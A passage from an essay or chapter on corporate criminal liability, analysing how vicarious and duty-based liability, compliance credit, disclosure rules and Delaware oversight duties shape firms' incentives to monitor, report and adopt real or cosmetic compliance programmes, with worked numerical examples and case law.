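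The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide work and knowledge into small parts, and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew everything. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by keeping employees in different departments from talking to each other.

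Later courts have mostly resisted combining what separate employees know to establish what a company knows. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this approach in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International, a government contractor. The court objected that a plaintiff could assemble guilty knowledge from pieces of innocent knowledge, even if the employees who held them had never been in contact. A company with 100,000 employees has so many of these pieces that it could "know" about an offence nobody had noticed. That would punish it for poor communication, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge.

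The doctrine is also a poor fit for crimes that require an intention to deceive. Facts known to different employees can be added together, but it makes little sense to combine their states of mind into an intention that none of them had. In 2004 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that in securities fraud cases it would normally look at the state of mind of the official who made the false statement.

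*Bank of New England* itself may support a narrower rule. The appeals court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, so some lawyers read it as a case of organisational wilful blindness. On that reading, a company would be liable for knowledge split among its employees only if it had deliberately kept the parts separate or ignored clear signs that they belonged together. This would spare a company that made an honest mistake, but prosecutors would again have to prove that someone meant to keep the company ignorant.

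In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement for hiding an ignition-switch defect from its regulator and customers. The concealment charge covered only the period from spring 2012, when, according to prosecutors, some employees understood that the switch could disable the airbags. If prosecutors could have combined what the company's engineers knew with what its files contained, they might have argued that the company knew by 2007, but they would still have had to prove that it intended to conceal the defect.

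## How liability rules change what a firm wants to find out

Under vicarious liability, a firm is liable for an employee's crime whether or not its managers knew about it, so it gains little from their ignorance. Even so, Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that the firm may do better not to look for misconduct. Monitoring discourages some employees from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence against the firm when others break it anyway.

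### When looking costs more than not looking

In Arlen's argument, the firm wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

expected cost = m + p(m) × n(m) × F.

Here m is what the firm spends on monitoring, n is the number of offences its employees commit, p is the chance that the authorities detect each one, and F is the fine. Monitoring lowers n, because fewer employees will risk an offence if they expect the firm to notice. But it raises p, because whatever the firm notices may reach the authorities. Invented figures show how the second effect can outweigh the first:

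| | Offences | Chance of detection | Fine per detected offence | Cost of monitoring | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10 per cent | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 30 per cent | $100,000 | $5,000 | $185,000 |
| Monitoring, with half the fine for firms that monitor and report | 6 | 30 per cent | $50,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |

Monitoring prevents four out of ten offences, yet it nearly doubles the firm's expected cost. Raising the fine to $200,000 an offence makes the problem worse, because the firm then expects to pay $200,000 if it doesn't monitor and $365,000 if it does. If the authorities instead halve the fine for firms that monitor and report what they find, monitoring becomes the cheaper choice.

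Without that discount, monitoring would have to cut offences from ten to three before it paid for itself, and even then the firm would undervalue it. If each offence does $10,000 of harm, cutting offences to three would prevent $70,000 of harm but lower the firm's expected fines by only $10,000. The firm would therefore spend no more than $10,000 on monitoring.

The argument depends on the firm's discoveries reaching the authorities. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give several reasons to expect this. American prosecutors can demand a company's records, and a company, unlike a person, has no constitutional right against self-incrimination. Employees may also report what they know, for a reward or because a statute requires it. In a case against the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government obtained evidence from the firm's documents and its recordings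 of traders' telephone calls.

If the firm could keep its findings secret, the chance of detection would stay at 10 per cent, and monitoring would reduce the firm's expected cost to $65,000. It would then have a good reason to monitor and conceal the results, which is one of the harms Wils feared.

The example also leaves out any profit from the offences. If the firm made $5,000 from each one, monitoring would cost it the profit on four of them, and a 50% discount on the fine would no longer be large enough. Arlen and Kraakman also assume that managers act in their shareholders' interest, which is doubtful given how companies pay executives. They reply that selfish managers weaken every liability rule and should not much affect which rule is best.

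The model shows that raising fines may be the wrong response when firms monitor too little. It cannot show how often vicarious liability discourages monitoring, because firms rarely know how many offences their employees commit or what share the firm detects.

### Which rule suits which task

Arlen and Kraakman compare liability rules by what each encourages a firm to do. They distinguish preventive measures, which make an offence harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make punishment more likely. Locks on a drug warehouse and bonuses tied to long-term profit are preventive measures, while monitoring, investigating and reporting are policing measures.

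| What the firm should do | Vicarious liability | Duty-based liability |
|---|---|---|
| Limit activities that cause harm | Works if the expected fine equals the harm | Works poorly, because a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that remains |
| Punish offenders itself | Works on the same condition | Courts would have to judge each offender again |
| Prevent offences | Usually better, because the firm knows its own business | Courts would have to judge details such as pay |
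| Monitor, investigate and report | May discourage all three | Works if courts can judge the firm's efforts |
| Convince employees that it will do so | Fails if they cannot check | Works, because a firm that doesn't do so pays more |

Vicarious liability works well for encouraging prevention because preventive measures don't raise the chance of detection. In the example, a new pay scheme that cost $5,000 and cut offences from ten to six would save the firm $35,000. A court would find it hard to make such a scheme a legal duty. Wells Fargo's sales bonuses, for instance, rewarded both good selling and false accounts, and a judge who reviewed them before the scandal would have had to decide which of the two they rewarded.

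The last row of the table covers monitoring that employees cannot see. Suppose a brokerage tells its dealers that it will record and review their calls. If they believe this, six of them commit fraud instead of ten, whether or not anyone listens to the recordings. The firm then expects to pay $60,000 if nobody listens and $185,000 if somebody does, so it has a financial incentive to announce the monitoring but not carry it out. Dealers can work this out and may ignore the announcement.

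Halving the fine for firms that monitor does not solve this problem on its own, because real monitoring still costs $95,000, more than the $60,000 a firm expects to pay if it only pretends to monitor. The penalty for firms that don't monitor has to rise as well. If it rises to $200,000 an offence, a firm that only pretends to monitor expects to pay $120,000, which is more than the $95,000 for real monitoring.

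Arlen and Kraakman generally favour this mixture of the two rules, which they call a composite regime. Every firm pays a fine for its employees' offences, and a firm that failed to monitor, investigate or report pays a much larger one. On average, the lower fine should cover the harm, so that the firm still has a reason to prevent offences.

The gap between the fines must also be wide enough to make reporting worthwhile. A firm that has found an offence will compare the lower fine with the higher one multiplied by the chance that the authorities find the offence on their own. With fines of $50,000 and $200,000, it gains by reporting if that chance is above 25 per cent.

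Arlen and Kraakman thought the US sentencing guidelines gave some large firms too little reason to report their own offences. If a senior manager of a company with 5,000 employees took part in the offence, self-reporting only halves the fine. The company then gains by reporting only if it thinks the authorities have at least an even chance of discovering the offence anyway. The guidelines of the time also denied credit for a compliance programme whenever certain senior managers took part, which left firms under ordinary vicarious liability for those managers' crimes.

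An all-or-nothing reduction in fines can fail too. A firm that doubts its staff will report offences promptly may give up on monitoring, because monitoring alone won't reduce its fine. Arlen and Kraakman therefore suspect that it usually works best to reduce the fine partially for each duty the firm meets.

High fines are limited as a deterrent because many firms cannot pay them. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that more than a third of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Hamdani and Klement argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of ruin can even discourage monitoring in professional firms, such as Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that collapsed after its prosecution in 2002.

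Suppose a firm's employees commit 40 offences, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a conviction, and a single conviction would destroy the firm. The firm then has a 99 per cent chance of collapse. If monitoring cut the number of offences to 24 but left the chance of conviction for each unchanged, the firm would still have a 92 per cent chance of collapse. If convictions led to ordinary fines instead, the same monitoring would cut the firm's expected penalties by 40 per cent.

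### Can courts tell good monitoring from bad?

A composite regime works only if courts can tell a real programme from a cosmetic one. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on the American shift towards duty-based liability, courts and agencies typically ask whether a firm has compliance structures that are supposed to detect misconduct. A cosmetic programme can have such structures, so it can pass this test.

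Suppose a cosmetic programme costs $1,000, deters nobody and leaves the chance of detection at 10 per cent. If a court halves the $100,000 fine because of it, the firm expects to pay $51,000, compared with $95,000 for a real programme. The real programme would be cheaper only if courts recognised almost nine in ten cosmetic ones. If the full fine were $200,000 and the reduced fine still $50,000, they would need to recognise only three in ten.

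But courts can also wrongly refuse the lower fine to firms with real programmes. If they did this to a fifth of those firms, they would have to detect about two-thirds of the cosmetic programmes. A larger gap between the two fines makes faking a programme less attractive, but it also makes each mistake about an honest firm more expensive.

Arlen and Kraakman are fairly optimistic about courts, because a judge can ask, as in an ordinary negligence case, whether the firm left out a further measure that would have prevented more harm than it cost. She need not work out the ideal programme. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when a court can compare a brokerage's recordings with its telephone records to see whether it taped every call. They add that even a badly defined duty should produce some monitoring, while vicarious liability may produce none.

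Human effort is harder to judge than equipment. It is easy to find out whether a company installed cameras, but much harder to establish how carefully anyone watched the screens. Hindsight can also distort the judgement, since an offence that has come to light can seem to have been easy to find.

The hardest part is estimating how many offences an extra measure would have prevented, because firms seldom know this. The blind tests that Garrett and Mitchell recommend could help. A firm that had planted fake transactions could show a court what share its staff caught, which would be much better evidence than a training record.

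A simpler rule would spare courts from judging programmes at all. The court would estimate the chance of detection and set the fine at

harm ÷ chance of detection.

In the example, monitoring would lower the fine from $100,000 to about $33,000. Each offence would then cost the firm $10,000 on average whether or not it monitored, and monitoring would cut its total expected cost from $100,000 to $65,000. Arlen and Kraakman prefer this rule where employees can see the monitoring or trust the firm to carry it out. The rule fails elsewhere because it gives the firm no reason to carry out hidden monitoring or to report the offences it finds.

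Where courts struggle to judge whether a compliance programme works, full immunity is riskier than a reduced penalty, because a firm with a convincing cosmetic programme would pay nothing. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that countries should not exempt companies from liability solely because they have adopted a programme that appears effective. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks the American system, with its generous credit for programmes that have failed, is already "more carrots than sticks".

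### Testing products and disclosing the results

Firms face a similar choice over product risks. A law that makes firms disclose what they know about these risks informs customers, but it can also discourage firms from investigating them. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

Suppose half of all new heater designs have a dangerous fault, which a manufacturer can detect with a test that costs $2 a heater. Customers would pay $100 for a heater they knew was safe, $40 for one they knew was faulty, and $70 for one that nobody had tested.

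If the manufacturer must publish any test result, testing earns it $70 on average, minus $2 for the test, so it does better to skip the test and sell the heater for $70. If disclosure is voluntary, it can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. But customers who see no result will suspect a bad one and offer only $40, so the manufacturer tests. It would earn slightly more if it could skip the test and convince customers that it hadn't tested. Mandatory disclosure makes that claim believable, provided that firms obey the law.

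Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the same trade-off. For any given amount of information, customers are better off if firms must disclose it, but firms acquire more information if they are allowed to withhold bad news. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be better for society. But Shavell (1994) showed that sellers who can hide bad results may spend too much on acquiring information, because they hope to charge more for a product with a good result.

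The effect of disclosure rules also depends on who pays for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell find the same trade-off when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, firms pay for the harm their products cause even if they were careful, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers who expect full compensation would pay the same for either heater, so the manufacturer gains nothing by hiding the fault.

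A manufacturer that pays for the injuries its heaters cause still has a reason to test them. Suppose half the heaters are faulty, a faulty heater causes $60 of harm on average, and fixing the fault costs $20. An untested heater then costs the manufacturer an average of $30 in compensation. If a test costs $2, testing every heater and fixing the faulty half costs an average of $12 a heater.

Arlen's finding that strict liability can discourage firms from looking applies when the harm might otherwise stay hidden. A bribe may never come to light unless the firm looks for it, whereas a customer whose heater catches fire already knows about the harm, so testing barely raises the chance that the manufacturer will have to pay. Some product risks are more like bribes. If a chemical causes cancer decades later, the manufacturer's own tests may be the best evidence against it, so it may prefer not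 to run them. A rule that makes firms liable only for dangers they knew about also gives them a reason not to look.

A duty to test deals with the problem more directly. Drug regulators will not normally approve a new medicine without clinical trials, so its manufacturer can't profit by skipping them. But the duty covers only the tests a regulator thinks to require, so a manufacturer that suspects some other danger may still prefer not to investigate it.

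### Directors' duties in Delaware

Liability can also change what directors want to know. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018) describes an older rule under which directors could rely on the honesty of their subordinates until something made them suspicious. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule in 1963 in a case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers. The rule gave directors little reason to look for misconduct, because it protected them from liability as long as nothing had made them suspicious.

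The *Caremark* decision changed this in 1996. Employees of Caremark, a health care company, had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients to it, and the company paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, wrote that a board must make sure the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to give senior managers and the board accurate information about legal compliance. But directors would be liable only for a failure so complete that it cast doubt on their good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court later described this as an "utter" failure to set up any controls, or a conscious failure to oversee those that existed.

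Courts dismissed most such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders alleged that managers had received warnings about contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure for managers to report on it.

The company had safety manuals and regular government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that these were not enough to defeat the claim, because the directors themselves had to make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk so central to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

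In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. It found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: that the board had no system of its own for overseeing aircraft safety, and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

The same court extended the duty to officers in January 2023. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information about their own areas and pass serious warnings upwards. It dismissed the case that March, after finding that the directors had responded to the problem.

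These decisions give directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system, since they can now be liable for having none. Once the system exists, shareholders may later accuse them of ignoring any report it produces. But directors who honestly try to respond are usually safe, even if they fail, so learning of a problem is risky mainly for those who would rather do nothing. A firm in Arlen's model is worse off, because it pays for offences that it tried hard to prevent.

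Liability rules have a more mixed effect on what directors record. Shareholders may inspect certain company documents before they sue, and in *Marchand* they relied on board minutes that did not mention regular discussions of food safety. Directors therefore gain by recording that they discussed a risk, but not necessarily by recording what they said. Minutes can note a safety presentation without describing its contents, and directors can keep their doubts out of emails, since shareholders used emails against Boeing's board.

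In 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If a company has not kept minutes, a court can order it to produce other records instead. Directors should now have less reason to fear candid emails, but they should still gain nothing by failing to keep minutes.

The duty on officers may matter more for what boards learn. Under the *McDonald's* ruling, an officer who knowingly omits a serious warning from his reports risks personal liability. Reporting the warning protects him and leaves the board to respond.

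### Evidence from environmental audits

American environmental law offers some evidence of how firms respond to such incentives. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had some form of privilege for environmental audits, according to Arlen and Kraakman. The laws varied, but generally nobody could obtain a firm's audit report or use it in court if the firm promptly reported and corrected any violation it found. Some laws also protected the auditors' notes and photographs.

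In Arlen's model, a privilege stops the firm's own audits from raising its chance of a fine, so auditing is worth its cost if it prevents enough offences. But Arlen and Kraakman thought audits would deter fewer employees under a privilege, because the privilege also keeps evidence against employees from prosecutors. This is a serious drawback if Arlen (2012) is right, in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, that the best deterrent generally combines punishing individuals with punishing the company.

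They also objected that a privilege removes a reason not to audit but doesn't give the firm a reason to audit if employees can't tell whether it will audit. And they argued that because the authorities catch fewer firms without access to their audits, the fines on those they do catch must be higher, perhaps more than the firms can pay.

Under a policy it announced in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency instead offers reduced penalties to firms that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it and correct it. These firms can generally avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness, and the agency generally does not recommend criminal charges against them. This is closer to the composite regime, though Arlen and Kraakman worried that firms that escaped criminal penalties would pay too little for the harm they caused.

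The agency considered its policy a success, but Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico questioned this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They compared the violations that firms disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and were more likely to concern failures to file reports and less likely to concern emissions.

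This fits the theory, since a firm that admits to illegal emissions may face expensive repairs and lawsuits that the agency cannot waive. But missing paperwork is also easier to find than illegal emissions, so the firms may have disclosed most of what they found.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The model predicts both results, because a firm has more reason to confess if it thinks the authorities will find the violation anyway, or if confessing brings a lighter penalty. Cartel members seem to have responded similarly when the United States made leniency automatic.

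Toffel and Short's later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that many were serious about the commitment. However, managers who volunteer a violation may already have decided to clean up, in which case the policy explains less of the improvement.

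Together, the studies reasonably support the prediction that firms report more when reporting costs them less. They offer much weaker evidence on whether a discount makes firms look harder for violations, because they rely on what firms chose to disclose. A factory that never audits itself looks the same in the agency's disclosure records as one that audits carefully and finds no violations.

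## Lighter penalties for firms that have a programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations. Many authorities go further and give compliance credit, a lighter charge or penalty for a firm that had a compliance programme at the time of the offence or agrees to set one up. They hope that more firms will adopt programmes and so commit fewer offences. But a firm can earn the credit with a programme that prevents nothing if it convinces the authority that the programme works.

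### How credit can produce cosmetic compliance

Kim Krawiec set out this danger in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Laws on corporate conduct are often vague, so firms, their lawyers and compliance consultants work out much of the detail when they put the law into practice, and they have an interest in making it easy to satisfy. Courts cannot easily tell whether a programme changes conduct, so firms invest in the parts that courts can see, such as codes and training. Krawiec expected this to lead to too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programmes that do not work.

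Wils draws on her work to explain who gains from compliance credit. Large companies can afford programmes, so the credit limits their liability and shifts prosecution towards smaller companies and individuals. The compliance industry gains customers. These interests may explain why such policies spread, but they don't show that the programmes fail, since consultants would also profit from selling programmes that worked.

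The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues found evidence that judges do accept visible structures as a sign of good conduct. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), they studied a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which a judge inferred from the presence of structures such as a grievance procedure or an equal opportunity policy that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structures worked. Judges did this more often over time, and were most likely to do it when the plaintiff had little power or the legal claim depended on something judges could not observe directly.

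In Edelman's explanation, employers decide what compliance looks like before courts do. When the law is unclear, personnel managers and lawyers create policies and complaint procedures. Once most large employers have these, people come to see them as the normal way to obey the law, and judges do too. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made such procedures part of a defence to some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

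Judges may have become more deferential partly because procedures improved, and their opinions do not show how many of the employers had discriminated. But a judge who does not ask whether a grievance procedure works cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

### Eleven firms in thirty years

American criminal courts have been less trusting of firms' programmes. Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received the reduction for an effective programme.

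One reason is that courts calculated a fine under the guidelines for only 2,421 of these organisations. The fine rules do not cover environmental offences and several other common types of offence, and a judge can skip the calculation if the organisation clearly cannot pay. Even among the 2,421, fewer than one in 200 received the credit.

Of the organisations for which the Commission had information, 89.6 per cent had no compliance programme and 398 had one of some kind. About 70 per cent of all the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms of that size seldom have a compliance department.

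Firms that did have a programme got the credit only if they reported the offence promptly to the authorities and no senior managers had taken part, according to Desio's *An Overview of the Organizational Guidelines*, an official summary of the rules as they stood in 2004. Yet 58.3 per cent of the organisations fined under the guidelines had their scores raised because managers took part in the offence or tolerated it. Only 1.5 per cent reported the offence before an investigation began, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility.

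The Commission relaxed the rule on senior managers in 2010. A firm can now receive credit even if they were involved, provided that its compliance chief reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the firm reported it promptly, and no compliance officer was involved. Reductions did not become common after the change, perhaps because a firm that met all these conditions would often have avoided court.

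The 11 successful organisations are not obvious examples to follow. Six had fewer than 50 employees, seven had their scores raised for involvement in or tolerance of the crime, and none had reported it to the authorities. The court papers do not describe their programmes in enough detail to show what impressed the judges.

The Commission suggests that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to prosecutions. The figures cannot establish this without a comparison with similar firms that were not prosecuted. If 90 per cent of those firms also lack a programme, the figures show no link between lacking one and being prosecuted. And in fiscal year 2021, 58 per cent of the sentenced organisations reported having a programme.

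The count also leaves out most of the credit that large firms receive. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a firm's programme when deciding whether to charge the firm, and a firm that avoids a conviction does not appear in the sentencing figures. Prosecutors therefore have far more influence than judges over how much credit a firm gets for its programme.

The most recent figures, for fiscal year 2025, follow the same pattern. Courts applied the fine guidelines to 36 of 110 organisations, and none of the 36 had reported its own offence, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. The Commission's *Organizations Section* shows that judges ordered 18 of the 110 to set up a compliance programme.

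### The dispute over cartel fines

Competition lawyers have debated compliance credit more thoroughly than anyone else. Wils opposes any reduction in a firm's cartel fine for having a programme. Damien Geradin, a competition lawyer and professor, argued in *A Reply to Wouter Wils* (2013) for a reduction, though not immunity, where the programme is robust. Both have some stake in the question, since Wils works for the European Commission, which refuses such reductions, and Geradin has advised companies on their programmes.

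Wils imagines four companies. The chief executive of company A would rather go bankrupt than break the law, and his staff feel the same way. The company has no programme and has never joined a cartel. Company B has paid several cartel fines. Its chief executive is shocked and replaces the managers responsible. He also pays for an excellent programme, and the offences stop.

Company C has a similar history and buys an identical programme, but its chief executive keeps the same extreme profit targets. His divisional managers conclude that the targets matter more, so they carry on with their cartels and hide them from the compliance staff. At company D, the chief executive runs the cartels himself and buys the programme to avoid suspicion.

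An authority that looked only at the programmes could not tell B, C and D apart. Wils thinks a longer checklist would not help, because a programme's effect depends on how it interacts with targets, leadership and company culture, and outsiders cannot measure that reliably at reasonable cost. Competition authorities would also struggle to learn the difference, because they never see the cases in which a programme prevented a cartel.

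Geradin doubts that the three programmes would be identical. A chief executive who runs cartels would avoid a programme with serious monitoring and protected reporting channels, since it might expose him. The authority could also put the burden of proof on the company. In its investigations, the authority already reads emails, minutes and board presentations and examines how a parent company controls its subsidiaries, so it should be able to recognise a sham programme.

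This is a good answer for company D, because an authority usually knows which executives took part by the time it sets the fine. Company C is a harder case, because its chief executive knows nothing of the cartels, its compliance staff are sincere, and its documents would show an ambitious company with a generous compliance budget. Geradin says a robust programme would also review the profit targets. But the authority would then have to judge whether a target was merely demanding or so extreme that managers could meet it only by colluding.

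Invented figures show why so much depends on this. Suppose a firm without a programme expects to pay €20 million in cartel fines. A cosmetic programme costs €1 million and prevents nothing, while a real one costs €6 million and prevents a quarter of the offences. The firm's total expected cost is then:

| | No discount | 10 per cent off for any programme | 10 per cent off for real programmes only |
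|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Cosmetic programme | €21 million | €19 million | €21 million |
| Real programme | €21 million | €19.5 million | €19.5 million |

Without a discount, the firm does best with no programme. With a discount, a real programme is worth paying for if the authority can identify real ones, as Geradin hopes. Otherwise the firm does best with a cosmetic programme, as Wils fears. The table leaves out the profits from the cartels, which only a real programme would reduce, so the incentive to fake a programme is stronger than the table shows.

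Geradin supports a discount partly because compliance departments are under constant pressure to cut costs, and a general counsel who can promise a lower fine if the company breaks the law will find it easier to get money for a programme. Wils objects that the discount amounts to a state subsidy that a company can collect only by breaking the law. If governments wanted to subsidise compliance programmes, it would make no sense to exclude companies that obey the law.

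Geradin and Wils also disagree about fairness. Geradin thinks it unfair to fine a company that made extensive efforts as heavily as one that made none. Wils replies that a programme is only a small part of what a company could have done, since it also controls whom it hires, how much authority it gives them and what targets it sets. He adds that the company keeps the profits of the cartel. Wils has the stronger argument where the company has profited, though a fine large enough to remove the profit could still leave room for a modest reduction.

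Wils accepts Arlen's argument that vicarious liability can discourage monitoring, but he thinks leniency already solves the problem for cartels. Leniency rewards a company only if it reports what it finds. A discount for having a programme also lowers the fine for a company that finds a cartel and keeps quiet, so it could weaken the incentive to report.

Geradin points out that leniency can favour the wrong company. Suppose companies X and Y join a cartel after each has paid fines for earlier ones. X had set up a robust compliance programme and stayed out of trouble for ten years before this cartel. Y's top managers run its cartels and see no value in a programme, but they know exactly when the cartel is about to collapse, so they report it first and Y escapes a fine, while X pays in full.

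Morell (2024), in the economic working paper *Should cartel sanctions be reduced*, sides with Wils, though for a different reason. Morell agrees that fines alone give companies too little reason to look for offences. But leniency adds a reason, because each company in a cartel wants to discover it in time to report it first. He concludes that under plausible assumptions leniency more than makes up for the shortfall, so a discount for programmes is unnecessary.

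Suppose, for example, that some employees have joined a cartel without the board's knowledge, and the fine would be €100 million. If the company does not search for misconduct, it has a 20 per cent chance of exposure and an expected fine of €20 million. An internal search costs €2 million and has an even chance of finding the cartel, but either way it creates records that raise the chance of exposure to 30 per cent. Without leniency, searching raises the expected cost to €32 million. If the company can report what it finds and receive immunity, the expected cost falls to €17 million.

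The result depends on the company being the first to report and on its decision-makers being willing to do so. Neither condition holds when senior managers run the cartel, but a discount for having a programme would not make them report it either. The argument also applies only to offences with several participants who can compete to confess first, which excludes cases such as a firm falsifying its own emissions readings without accomplices.

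Wils discusses a suggestion by Anne Riley and Margaret Bloom that, instead of giving discounts, authorities could raise the fine for a company that had made no genuine effort to comply. He concedes that this avoids most of the drawbacks of a discount, as long as the authority doesn't lower the ordinary fine to compensate. But it would in effect oblige every company to have a programme, including those like company A that obey the law without one. Geradin also opposes the idea, arguing that companies would do only the minimum needed to meet the requirement.

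### What competition authorities do

The European Commission has followed Wils's approach for decades. Skadden's *Compliance programmes and antitrust fines* (2016) quotes the Commission's guidance to companies on whether a programme can reduce a fine: "The answer is: No". Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said in 2011 that if a company is caught in a cartel, its programme is "a failed programme by definition", according to Competition Policy International. This goes too far, since a programme that prevents nine cartels and misses a tenth has not failed. But it means the Commission does not have to judge programmes at all.

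The Commission used to be more generous. In seven decisions between 1982 and 1992, it reduced fines for companies that set up a programme after its investigation began. One of these companies, British Sugar, later joined a cartel, and the Commission treated the breach of the company's own programme as a reason to raise the second fine.

In Britain, the Office of Fair Trading cut fines by up to 10 per cent for companies that had taken adequate steps to ensure compliance, and its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, kept the discount. Wils lists 17 cases from 2002 to 2011 in which companies received the discount. They include the Arriva and FirstGroup bus case and the toy case, in which staff evidently knew the rules they were breaking.

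France cut fines by up to 10 per cent for companies that settled and promised to set up or improve a programme. Wils thought this better than crediting an existing programme, because the authority is telling a guilty company to prevent the next offence. Geradin objected that it rewarded companies for waiting until they were caught. The French authority stopped giving these reductions for serious cartels in 2017, saying that companies should have programmes anyway. Germany, by contrast, changed its competition law in 2021 to let the authority take account of precautions a company took before the offence as well as after it.

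The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department long agreed with the European Commission. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the Division thought that leniency already offered enough of an incentive, and that a company whose senior managers had joined or ignored a cartel could not claim to have an effective programme. In July 2019 the Division changed its policy and began to consider programmes when deciding on charges as well as penalties. A company that misses out on leniency because another reported first can now hope for a deferred prosecution agreement instead of a conviction.

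Under the Division's guidance, prosecutors begin by asking whether the programme addressed criminal antitrust offences, whether it detected the offence and helped the company report it promptly, and how far senior managers were involved. Klawiter (2019) saw great benefits in the new policy but called the role of senior executives its major limitation. If most cartels involve senior managers, few of the companies that need credit for their programmes will qualify for it.

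The Division updated the guidance in November 2024. Prosecutors now ask which messaging services employees use for business, whether the messages disappear, and why the company chose its settings for keeping or deleting them. They also look at pricing software and at whether confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting misconduct to the authorities.

A cosmetic programme can satisfy a question about training more easily than the questions about messages, which concern evidence that the company either has or lacks. But a company can keep every message and still learn little from them if its lawyers have taught staff to avoid "hot words", terms that would look bad in court. Such training may make emails less informative without changing what people do. Sennheiser's staff went further and described price-fixing in the language of compliance.

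### Offences of failing to prevent a crime

British criminal law goes beyond discounts by making a good programme a complete defence to some offences. Prosecutors had found it hard to convict large companies because they had to show that someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. The Bribery Act 2010 created an offence that a company commits if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company is liable even if no director knew, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

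Parliament extended the idea to the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023:

| | Failure to prevent bribery | Failure to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| In force | July 2011 | September 2025 |
| Organisations covered | Businesses of any size | Large ones, which meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million |
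| Who must be meant to benefit | The organisation | The organisation, or clients it serves |
| Defence | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or proof that it was reasonable to have none |

This is duty-based liability with full immunity, so a firm could escape punishment with a programme that only appears effective, as Arlen and Kornhauser warned.

The first jury to consider the defence rejected it in 2018 and convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees. The company had paid bribes to win office contracts. A new chief executive discovered them, stopped a further payment and reported the matter to the police. At trial the company argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate procedures, and pointed to its general policies on honesty and its controls on payments. By the time it was convicted, the company was dormant and had no money,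 so the judge imposed no penalty.

The verdict gave small companies a reason to write a specific policy on bribery, but it may also have made them wary of reporting their own offences. Larger companies have tended to settle rather than argue the defence in court, as the engine maker Rolls-Royce did in 2017 for £497 million. A company that settles normally accepts that its procedures were inadequate, so judges have had few chances to say what adequate procedures would be.

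A programme gives no such protection when a senior manager commits the crime. Since December 2023, a British company has been criminally liable for bribery, fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The defence therefore covers the offences a programme has the best chance of preventing, those of junior staff and outside agents. The offence of failing to prevent fraud applies only to conduct since September 2025, so it will take years to find out whether it reduces fraud.

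### Repeat offenders

American prosecutors more often use settlements to make a guilty company improve its programme. If these reforms worked well, few companies should need to settle again. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

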